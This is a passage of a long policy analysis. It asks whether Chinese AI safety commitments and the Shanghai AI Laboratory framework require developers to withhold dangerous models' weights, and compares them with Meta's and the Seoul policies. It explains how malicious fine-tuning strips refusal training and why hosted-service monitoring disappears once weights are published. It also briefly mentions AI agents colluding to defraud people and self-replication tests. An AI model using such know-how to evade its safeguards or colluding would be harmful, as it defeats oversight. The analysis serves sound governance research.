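# When Chinese AI Safety Frameworks and Industry Commitments Call for Withholding Model Weights

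## What publishing a model's weights changes, and how a safety rule can govern it

China's leading AI developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models for anyone to download. Since late 2024, Chinese industry bodies, laboratories and companies have written documents on how developers should handle models with dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons. Developers cannot take back weights they have published, so a safety document can keep a dangerous model out of circulation only if it governs the decision to publish. It remains an open question whether any of the Chinese documents requires developers to withhold such a model's weights.

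### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. After training, they hold nearly everything the model has learned, and the software for running them is mostly standard and free. In October 2026, the American company Meta released the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at any one step. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without anything more from Meta. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold and run the whole model.

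*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

The alternative is a hosted service. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Between full secrecy and a public download lie several release modes, meaning ways of making a model available. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's safety policy of April 2026, distinguishes five:

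- internal deployment, to Meta's own staff only
- limited deployment, to vetted outside parties
- controlled deployment, to a small percentage of product users
- closed release, widely available in Meta's products but without the weights
- open release, in which Meta publishes the weights

In a staged release, a developer moves through such modes in order, watching what happens at each step and publishing the weights last, if at all.

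Many people may still use a published model through a hosted service. Together AI, Fireworks AI and other companies run Muse Spark Open on their own servers, and each can filter requests or turn customers away. But each host decides which controls to apply, and a user who dislikes them can download the weights instead.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts its model can look for patterns of abuse in the requests it receives, check who its customers are, and close accounts. It can also filter out harmful questions and answers, and restore the old version if a new one causes problems. These service-level safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not included when the weights are published.

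Tse and colleagues point out that many safety protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release, and that publishing the weights ends all three. The developer can no longer trace a harmful use to the person behind it. It can publish a filter with the model, but anyone running their own copy can switch the filter off. A company that hosts a model can correct a flaw for every user at once, while a corrected version of a published model helps only those who install it.

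Some protections remain after the weights are published, chiefly the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. This protection is weak because a user who has the weights can train the model further to remove the refusals, a practice known as malicious fine-tuning. The licence also still applies, and Meta released Muse Spark Open under one with limited commercial terms. But the developer has to find a breach before it can enforce the licence, and it can no longer see how people use the model.

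Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer that starts with a hosted service can publish the weights later, but once others have downloaded them, it cannot recall the copies or stop people from passing them on, altered or not. This makes testing errors more serious. If a laboratory underestimates a hosted model's ability to break into computer networks, it can add filters or withdraw the model when it discovers the error. It cannot impose either measure on copies that others have downloaded. Models also tend to become more capable after release, as users build better tools around them or train them on specialised material, so the developer has to judge before publication what the model might later be able to do with such changes.

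Hosted models can still cause harm, because users trick them into harmful answers and providers see only part of what customers do with the output. Open weights also have benefits. They let outside researchers check a developer's claims and study a model's inner workings. They let organisations with sensitive data run a model on their own premises, and they give defenders a tool for finding flaws in their own software. A rule that withholds weights gives up some of these benefits.

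Tse and colleagues also argue that the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Meta's demonstration on two desktop computers weakens the argument about running a model, but it has less bearing on retraining one, which is much more demanding.

### How a capability threshold works

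A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, tighten security, or stop a release. AI companies began publishing policies based on such thresholds in September 2023, and more followed after international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a deployment.

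Meta's policy is the most useful comparison because Meta, like the Chinese developers, publishes weights. Meta (2025) set out the original rule in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause it, and list the abilities the model would need. Meta then tests for those abilities and assigns the model one of three risk levels based on uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chances of carrying out the scenario. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. They therefore measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, so every capable model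 already in circulation can lower the measured risk of the next one.

Meta's 2025 instruction for models at the "high" risk level was "Do not release". A model was at this level if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario but was not enough to carry the scenario out. Meta would limit access to a core research team and work on safeguards until the risk fell to "moderate", the level at which release was allowed. The rule therefore barred Meta from using the model in its products as well as from publishing the weights.

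Meta rewrote the rule in April 2026.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" from 2026) | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Release. | Model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Deploy. |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
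| Critical | Model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |

The new labels are partly a retreat. Meta states in the change log that every level now permits the company to proceed once it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". But the versions differ less in practice than the labels suggest. The 2025 text also allowed the release of a "high" model after mitigation, and the 2026 text still forbids deployment without mitigation. The 2026 definition of "critical" is also broader, because a model no longer has to be the essential factor in a scenario to qualify.

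Under the 2026 text, Meta assesses a model for the particular way it plans to release it, and this matters more for open weights than the text's more conspicuous parts. In cybersecurity, Meta begins with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75 per cent in every category stays at "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, it counts provisionally as "high", and Meta holds back that deployment until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a realistic corporate network. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it also measures what the model can do after further training and judges the safeguards against attackers who can retrain it. For a hosted service, Meta considers only attackers who send requests from outside.

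The same model could therefore meet the standard as a hosted service but not as a download. The 2026 text does not directly require Meta to withhold the weights of a "high" model, but Meta would have to withhold them if it applied its own standard strictly and found that the safeguards did not survive retraining.

Since April 2026, the text has also assigned the decision to the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, rather than to "a leadership team" as in 2025. Meta commits to publishing a risk report for each closed or open release, and to updating it when, for example, a model moves from closed deployment to open release. It makes no such commitment when it decides to hold a model back.

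Meta's releases since then show the policy in use. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, rated the model "high" before mitigation and concluded that safeguards had cut the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta released the model. When it published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, Meta cited a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It reported that the model had received extra safety training and had met the framework's thresholds for release. The documentation published with the model included detailed results, but Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report, so outsiders could download the weights before they could read the complete case for publishing them.

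Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This is a general practice that Wang did not tie to a threshold. A company can withhold weights for commercial or other reasons even if no rule requires it, and can reverse that decision just as freely.

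### Four questions for the Chinese documents

Meta's example suggests what to look for in a document that is meant to govern dangerous models. Four questions apply to each of the Chinese texts:

1. Is publishing the weights a separate decision from launching a hosted service? If one approval covers both, a developer can clear a model on the strength of filters and monitoring that the downloaded copy will lack.
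2. Is there a stated level of risk or capability? A general duty to prevent severe harm leaves the developer to settle, model by model, what counts as severe.
3. Must the developer delay or withhold the weights when a model reaches that level? A duty to add safeguards is weaker, and for a published model much depends on whether the safeguards have to survive retraining.
4. Who decides, and does anyone outside the company learn of the decision? A developer that tests its own model, applies its own threshold and reports to nobody can set the rule aside unseen.

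### Who wrote the documents

Four organisations stand behind the earliest of the Chinese texts and several of the later ones. None of them is a regulator.

Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, focusing on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. With Shanghai AI Laboratory, it wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets "red lines" and "yellow lines" for dangerous models. Its partner for the open-weight framework of November 2026 was Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), a developer that itself publishes model weights.

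Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, the lab's main purpose is to support China's AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and has built a safety benchmark that tests whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

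The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018, and in 2024 it worked with Concordia AI to collect examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced models.

CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies, academic institutions and others in the field. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judges that this role probably gives the think tank strong influence over Chinese AI companies. The AIIA issued its safety commitments in December 2024, seven months before the first version of the Shanghai framework.

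## The AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including most of the country's leading AI developers, endorsed the AIIA's six "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called them the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. The commitments are voluntary and have no binding enforcement.

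### The six commitments

The full English text consists of a preamble and six paragraphs. It is available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

In the first commitment, each signatory promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams that assess risks, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. In the same paragraph, signatories promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines" and "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", both of which bear on published weights.

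In the second commitment, signatories promise to red-team their models (have experts attack them to find out how they fail) before releasing or updating them. For large models, they will prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where a wrong answer could hurt an ordinary customer. The commitment does not mention cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, so a company could fully keep it without ever measuring the abilities that make published weights dangerous.

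Under the third commitment, companies guard their training data against poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples, and they encrypt operational data and control access to it. Under the fourth, they monitor the software and hardware infrastructure that runs their AI systems, hire or train people to attack it in simulated break-ins, and prepare to respond to security incidents. Both commitments concern systems that the company operates. Neither includes anything about the theft of model weights, and neither applies to a copy of a model that runs on someone else's computer.

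The fifth commitment, on transparency, is more relevant to open weights. Signatories promise to disclose how they govern safety, to describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and to warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. A developer can publish such documentation with the weights to inform people who download the model, but the documentation does not restrict how they use the model.

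Under the sixth commitment, companies will study the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and robots. They will share their findings with the public.

### Open source, release and stopping

A search of the English text for the words that matter to a release decision gives a short list:

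- **Open source** occurs once, in the first commitment.
- **Release** occurs once, in the promise to red-team models before their release or update.
- **Deployment** occurs three times: in the phrase about managing risk across the life cycle, in the promise to monitor infrastructure, and in a general wish to develop and deploy AI for good.
- **Threshold** and **red line** do not occur. The nearest equivalent is the "safety risk baselines".
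- **Stop**, **pause**, **delay** and **withhold** do not occur, and neither does any other word for holding a model back.
- **Weights** does not occur.

The baselines could in principle serve as capability thresholds. A company might decide that no model it releases may give real help to someone breaking into a corporate network, and fail any model that does. But the signatories did not agree on what a baseline should measure, whether a company should publish it, or what should happen when a model falls short.

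The Chinese wording is a little more specific than the English. This comparison uses the 2025 revision of the commitments, which the news site Secrss (2025) republished in both languages. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that the revision left the first five commitments unchanged. In Chinese, the baselines are ones that "meet actual needs", which lets each company fit them to its own circumstances. The open-source clause literally reads "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures". This refers to the act of publishing, while the English phrase "open-source initiatives" could refer to almost any activity. On a demanding reading, a company must therefore take safety measures when it publishes that it would not have to take for a hosted service.

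However, the clause does not specify the measures, and it presupposes that the company publishes the model. Extra training to refuse harmful requests would satisfy it, and arguably a licence condition or a warning in the documentation would too. Withholding the weights is hard to describe as a measure that a company takes when open-sourcing a model, because a company that withholds them is not open-sourcing the model.

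Suppose a signatory's red team discovers that a new model can find and exploit flaws in a company's network with little human help. The developer has met the second commitment by running the test before release. It adds refusal training, which meets the first, and describes the risk in the documentation, which meets the fifth. If it then publishes the weights and a user removes the refusals within days, the developer still hasn't broken any of its commitments.

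*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2024 commitments in different words, including a pledge to assess safety before models and services "are made public". That phrase is not in the AGORA text or in the Chinese text of the revision. Even if it came from an authentic version, it would add only a duty to assess safety.

### The companies that signed

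Four of the signatories were start-ups known for their language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Six were large technology groups or parts of them: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance. iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm are older AI companies. The security firm 360, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom completed the list. (Some are hard to recognise in the English version, which translates registered company names literally and so turns DeepSeek into "DeepQuest" and MiniMax into "Xiyu".)

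Several of these companies were already publishing model weights when they signed or started soon afterwards. In January 2025, Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counted DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the makers of world-class models and judged Chinese developers especially strong in open source. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, described 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models. MiniMax published the weights of large language models in January 2025, and Baidu and Huawei did so that June. Zhipu has continued to publish weights into 2026, and Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, named its GLM-5.2 among the models rapidly closing the gap with the frontier.

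The open-source clause was thus a promise about the main way many signatories distribute their work. Moonshot AI, an important publisher of weights and the maker of the Kimi models, did not sign in 2024 and was not among the companies that joined in 2025.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, seven months before the Chinese commitments appeared, the British and South Korean governments announced at an international AI summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Like the Chinese commitments, these are voluntary, but they set out a series of steps that can end with a company refusing to release a model.

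The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it, considering foreseeable misuse and how well its safeguards work. It defines thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It also sets out how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

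| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release or update, with no severe threats named |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a safety leader and set up teams |
| Public information | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Capabilities, limitations, suitable fields, potential risks |
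| Level of risk | Company defines thresholds and explains them | Company defines "baselines" |
| Risk that safeguards cannot reduce enough | Do not develop or deploy | Nothing |
| Published safety framework | Due by the Paris summit | Nothing |
| Outside assessment | Consider results from independent evaluators and governments, as appropriate | General "oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Security of unreleased weights | Invest in protecting them | Nothing |
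| Open source | Nothing | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Data and infrastructure | General investment in cybersecurity | Detailed promises on poisoning, encryption, simulated attacks and incident response |

The Chinese drafters kept the parts of the Seoul text that describe how a responsible company organises itself. Some phrases are so similar that Singer concludes the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. For instance, the Seoul signatories hope their models will help with "the world's greatest challenges", and the Chinese signatories with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". The drafters left out the parts of the Seoul text that tie a company's decisions to its test results, from the threshold to the promise not to deploy.

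Singer suggests a plausible political reason, though only as a possibility. The Chinese government may have wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage, and red lines could have looked too restrictive.

The Seoul text does not mention open source or open weights, and it refers to weights only in a commitment to secure unreleased ones. It also does not define "deploy", but in the ordinary sense of the word, a developer that publishes a model deploys it. A developer that applied the Seoul stopping rule strictly would therefore have to withhold the weights if retraining could undo the safeguards that kept the risk below the threshold, as under Meta's policy. Companies have to draw that conclusion themselves, because the text does not state it. The AIIA's commitments include an open-source clause but no stopping rule.

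### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. The UK government emphasized its presence, stating that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Zhipu therefore already had stronger obligations than those in the AIIA's text when it signed that text in December. It had committed to publish, by February 2025, a framework that set thresholds, explained them, and gave a procedure for handling a model that reached one.

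Zhipu did not publish a framework. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the Chinese signatories had. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies, reports the same about Zhipu, which it lists as Z.ai. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and Zhipu answered its questionnaire.

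The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a grading sheet from the previous November, conflicts with this. It lists Z.ai as having published a framework and putting it into practice. The later entry is more credible. METR's count of published policies from about the same time as the earlier sheet included no Chinese company, and the institute's own 2026 panel urged Z.ai to publish a framework because it had none.

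The missing framework matters more than a missed deadline usually would because, under the Seoul text, a company's promise not to deploy takes effect at thresholds the company itself defines. Zhipu had published no thresholds, so nobody outside the company could show that it had promised to withhold a particular model. Meanwhile, it kept publishing weights. Z.ai put its name to a framework only in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, when it published one for open-weight models with Concordia AI.

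Indifference to extreme risk is not an obvious explanation. Peng Zhang, Z.ai's chief executive, signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He was the only chief executive to have signed among those of the nine leading developers compared by the Future of Life Institute. The same report criticised Z.ai for leaving its strategy on extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which reviewers described as "complete passivity".

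Two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had signed together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from Nvidia and Magic, but not from MiniMax or 01.AI.

Some companies outside China also failed to comply. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish a framework. A comparison of the signatories with METR's list shows that the five from outside China were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. Mistral also publishes weights, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for its safety framework, below the D minus it gave Z.ai.

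### The second round, July 2025

According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the December commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as reference points. Both policies contain capability thresholds, so CAICT's staff evidently knew of this approach, which the December commitments had not adopted.

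On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and its partners released a revised version of the commitments, renamed the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. They published it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

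The revision changed the sixth commitment and added a seventh. The sixth no longer mentions agents and robots, and companies now promise to better assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse "in high-risk scenarios". In the seventh, on international cooperation, they promise to take part in discussions of AI safety, exchange experience in assessing and reducing risks, and support public education.

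The clause on misuse is the closest the commitments come to addressing the dangers that capability thresholds cover, but they define neither "frontier fields" nor "high-risk scenarios". They also don't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, although Concordia AI reported that Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse them. Read most broadly, a duty to "prevent" abuse could require a developer to withhold a dangerous model's weights. But because the clause names no specific risk or capability level, a company could equally claim to have met the duty by training its model to refuse harmful requests.

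Accounts of who signed differ. According to Concordia AI, a new website run by CAICT and the AIIA listed five signatories in addition to the original seventeen: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecommunications manufacturer ZTE. By this count, the 22 signatories include DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round".

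Both accounts could be accurate if the website combined the signatories of the two versions and DeepSeek had endorsed only the first. The original companies may also have had no separate occasion to sign the second, in which case DeepSeek's absence would be weak evidence of its views. The answer matters less for open weights than the attention to it suggests, because the open-source clause and the promise to test before release did not change between versions, and DeepSeek had accepted both in 2024. At most, it did not endorse the new wording on misuse and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not publish its own release policy until December 2026.

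The website also published brief summaries of 43 common practices, the first public account of what signatories had done. Concordia AI found them fairly generic and lacking in detail about individual companies. The summaries covered signatories' safety teams and model testing, but not whether a test had ever led any company to change or delay a release. CAICT said it would promote the revised commitments through testing, verification and further disclosure.

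Individual companies disclosed little more. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. They also note reports that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but had not published the results. If those reports are right, at least one signatory was examining dangerous abilities in more depth than the commitments called for, and outsiders could not see what it did with the findings.

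### Convergence with foreign practice

Some evidence beyond similar wording supports the view that the commitments are a real step towards foreign practice. Before December 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese developer that had publicly made a promise of this kind. Under the new commitments, most of the important Chinese developers agreed to have someone in charge of safety and to test models before release. Singer argues that China often prepares to join an international arrangement by first launching a domestic version in its own political language. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first international AI safety summit in 2023.

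The AIIA's ties to the industry ministry also give its texts more weight than their voluntary form implies. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020, working groups under CAICT officials drafted a self-discipline pledge and recommendations that later became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This suggests that even a vague pledge can develop into a binding rule.

The case against the commitments is decisive on the release of weights, because a company can keep every promise and still publish a model of any ability. The signatories did not have to state a threshold and had no duty to stop. Concordia AI welcomed the commitments but observed that the Seoul text put more emphasis on defining critical levels of risk. The three companies that accepted a stopping rule in Seoul had not published the thresholds needed to apply it.

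Chinese developers moved towards their foreign counterparts on internal organisation, testing and disclosure, but not on when a company must refuse to release a model. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line. Outsiders can notice such changes because those companies still publish thresholds, whereas the AIIA's signatories had published none.

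### The four questions

1. **Is publishing the weights a separate decision?** Only to a small degree. Signatories agree to take safety measures when they open-source a model, which recognises publication as an event with risks of its own. They do not agree to approve it separately, and the promise to red-team before release applies to a hosted service and a public download alike. A company can run one set of tests, with its filters switched on, and use the result for both.

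2. **Is there a stated level of risk or capability?** No. Each company sets its own baselines and may keep them private. The 2025 wording on misuse adds a subject to assess but no level.

3. **Must a developer delay or withhold the weights?** No, in either version. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had accepted such a duty in principle through the Seoul commitments, for any model whose risk they could not keep below their own thresholds.

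4. **Who decides, and does anyone outside learn of it?** The company decides. It must name a leader responsible for safety, but that person need not have the power to block a release. The public should receive a description of the model and its risks. Neither the public nor CAICT has a right to hear why a company judged a model safe enough to publish, or that it considered keeping the weights back.

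## The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework of 2025 and its 2026 revision

The companies that signed the AIIA's commitments promised to set "safety risk baselines" without agreeing on what a baseline should measure. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference where CAICT released the revised commitments, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which is far more specific. It sets out outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable, early warnings that a model is approaching them, and a deployment rule for each level of risk. Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI models. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026.

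A developer that applied Framework 1.0 strictly would withhold any model in the highest risk class, and so keep its weights private. The developer may release a model one class lower under controls, but the main controls work only while the weights stay on the developer's own servers.

### The "AI-45° Law"

The red and yellow lines come from the "45-degree law" that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and chief scientist, presented at the World AI Conference in 2024. Zhou proposed that developers improve safety and capability at the same pace, which would form a 45-degree diagonal on a graph of one against the other. Zhou also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits.

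*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou co-authored, set out the proposal in writing. It is dated 24 December 2024, the same day the AIIA's signatories endorsed commitments that contained no thresholds. The paper places the red line at irreversible catastrophic outcomes, an idea it takes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The yellow line is an earlier warning. Yang and colleagues meant it to complement responsible scaling policies, the threshold-based safety policies that Anthropic and other companies had begun to publish.

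The idea soon gained official support. AI Frontiers reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association, in its founding document of February 2025, called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Zhou is one of the association's leaders. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, highlighted the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

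The law treats safety as a quality that the developer builds into the model, and neither of its two axes concerns how the model reaches its users. This approach works reasonably well for a hosted model, because people use the version that the developer made safe. But anyone who retrains a published model's weights can move it off the diagonal.

### The six stages

Under Framework 1.0, a developer works through six stages, and Framework 2.0 keeps the same sequence:

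1. In risk identification, the developer lists the severe harms that a model might cause. They fall into four groups: misuse, accidents, loss of human control, and systemic risks, such as those that arise when many AI systems interact.
2. In setting risk thresholds, the developer draws the red and yellow lines for each kind of harm.
3. In risk analysis, the developer tests whether the model has crossed a yellow line.
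4. In risk evaluation, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. In risk mitigation, the developer takes the measures that the zone requires and then judges how much risk remains.
6. In risk governance, the developer decides who is responsible for the other five stages and who reviews their work.

The third stage starts before the model exists. According to Zhang and colleagues, Framework 1.0 recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from a model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Developers then test the finished model before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. The forecast is especially valuable to a developer that intends to publish weights. If it suggests the model will be dangerously good at cyberattacks, the developer can change the training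 plan or decide to offer only a hosted service before customers and investors expect a download.

### Environment, threat source and capability

A model's abilities do not settle on their own whether it has crossed a line. The framework's method, E-T-C analysis, combines three considerations, which Tse and colleagues define in their companion document:

- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the laws that apply and the oversight available.
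- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a malicious user, a model with the wrong goals, or an employee who makes a mistake.
- The enabling capability (C) is the set of abilities that make the harm possible. The most important are bottleneck capabilities, whose presence or absence largely decides whether the harm can happen.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which the laboratory applied Framework 1.0 to existing models, describes three example environments for a cyberattack. In the first, criminals run a model on anonymous servers whose owners ignore complaints. In the second, attackers control a network of more than fifty machines in different places and use it to strike many targets at once. In the third, a state unit works from computers isolated from outside networks and draws on a private stock of software flaws that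 others have not discovered.

The threat sources range from attackers who want to reach more victims at lower cost to state-sponsored groups that strike several strategic targets. The model needs specialised security knowledge as well as general skill at reasoning, writing code and using tools.

In the third environment, the computer is cut off from every network and cannot send requests to a hosted service, so the state unit needs its own copy of the model. It would have to steal the weights of a closed model, but it could download those of a published one.

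E-T-C analysis therefore gives a developer good reason to consider how it will release a model. Tse and colleagues note that a change of environment can greatly alter a model's risk even if its abilities don't change. When a developer publishes the weights, the environment no longer includes its oversight, and the threat sources now include everyone it would have refused as a customer. A careful developer would run the analysis once for the hosted service and once for the downloadable weights, and might place the model in a different zone each time.

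The laboratory's own use of the method shows how easily evaluators can skip this step. For one set of hacking exercises, it specified one environment, an isolated test computer with hacking tools and internet access, and one threat source, a moderately knowledgeable attacker exploiting known flaws. Because both were fixed, models could differ only in capability. The laboratory also assigned no zone for collusion, in which several AI agents work together to defraud people, explaining that an assessment of model capability alone could not determine that risk. Its zones for the other risks therefore describe mainly what a model can do, with little about how people obtain it.

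### The lines for biology and cyberattacks

The laboratory's report defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one. A developer cannot wait for an unacceptable outcome, so it looks for evidence that a model could cause one.

One of the biological red lines in Framework 1.0, as Zhang and colleagues quote it, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with standard tests, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, a set of practical research tasks. The tests produce scores, but the quoted red line contains no number, so someone has to decide which score means that a barrier has fallen, how far, and for whom. This was a practical problem in 2025, when the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models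 it tested belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk.

The wording also makes the method of release relevant, perhaps unintentionally. A hosted model that answers advanced virology questions only for verified research institutes lowers barriers for few people who could not already get such help. If the developer publishes the weights and users remove the refusals, the same model lowers barriers for anyone with suitable hardware. A developer could reasonably conclude that releasing the weights crosses the red line while hosting the model does not.

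Zhang and colleagues report that Framework 1.0 has its own detailed thresholds for cyber offence. The laboratory tests for two ways a model could add to the danger. The first, which the laboratory calls uplift, is helping a human attacker, so that people with less skill can carry out more sophisticated attacks. The second, autonomy, is running the whole attack, from scouting the target to reaching the final objective.

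Whether a model is hosted or downloadable makes an especially large difference when it can act autonomously. The laboratory worries mainly that automated attackers could work very fast and in great numbers. A company that hosts the model can limit how many copies a customer runs and stop them all by closing the account, but someone who has the weights can run as many copies as their computers allow.

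### The three zones

The laboratory attaches a deployment rule to each zone. Its rules for 2025 were:

- Green: the risk is manageable, and the developer may deploy the model routinely, with continuous monitoring.
- Yellow: the developer must strengthen its mitigations and keep deployment controlled.
- Red: the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

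The red rule applies to deployment of any kind, including publication, so a suspension of deployment would keep the weights private. Zhang and colleagues say that crossing a red line could lead to restrictions on further development or "public release of the model". Neither the rule nor their description distinguishes between releasing weights for download and offering the model as a hosted service.

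This is a much stronger rule than anything in the AIIA's commitments, but its wording leaves developers some discretion. The laboratory requires suspending "development and/or deployment", so a developer could stop work on the model's successor while leaving the model itself in circulation. Zhang and colleagues also write that crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions, which is weaker than the laboratory's statement that the red zone makes suspension necessary.

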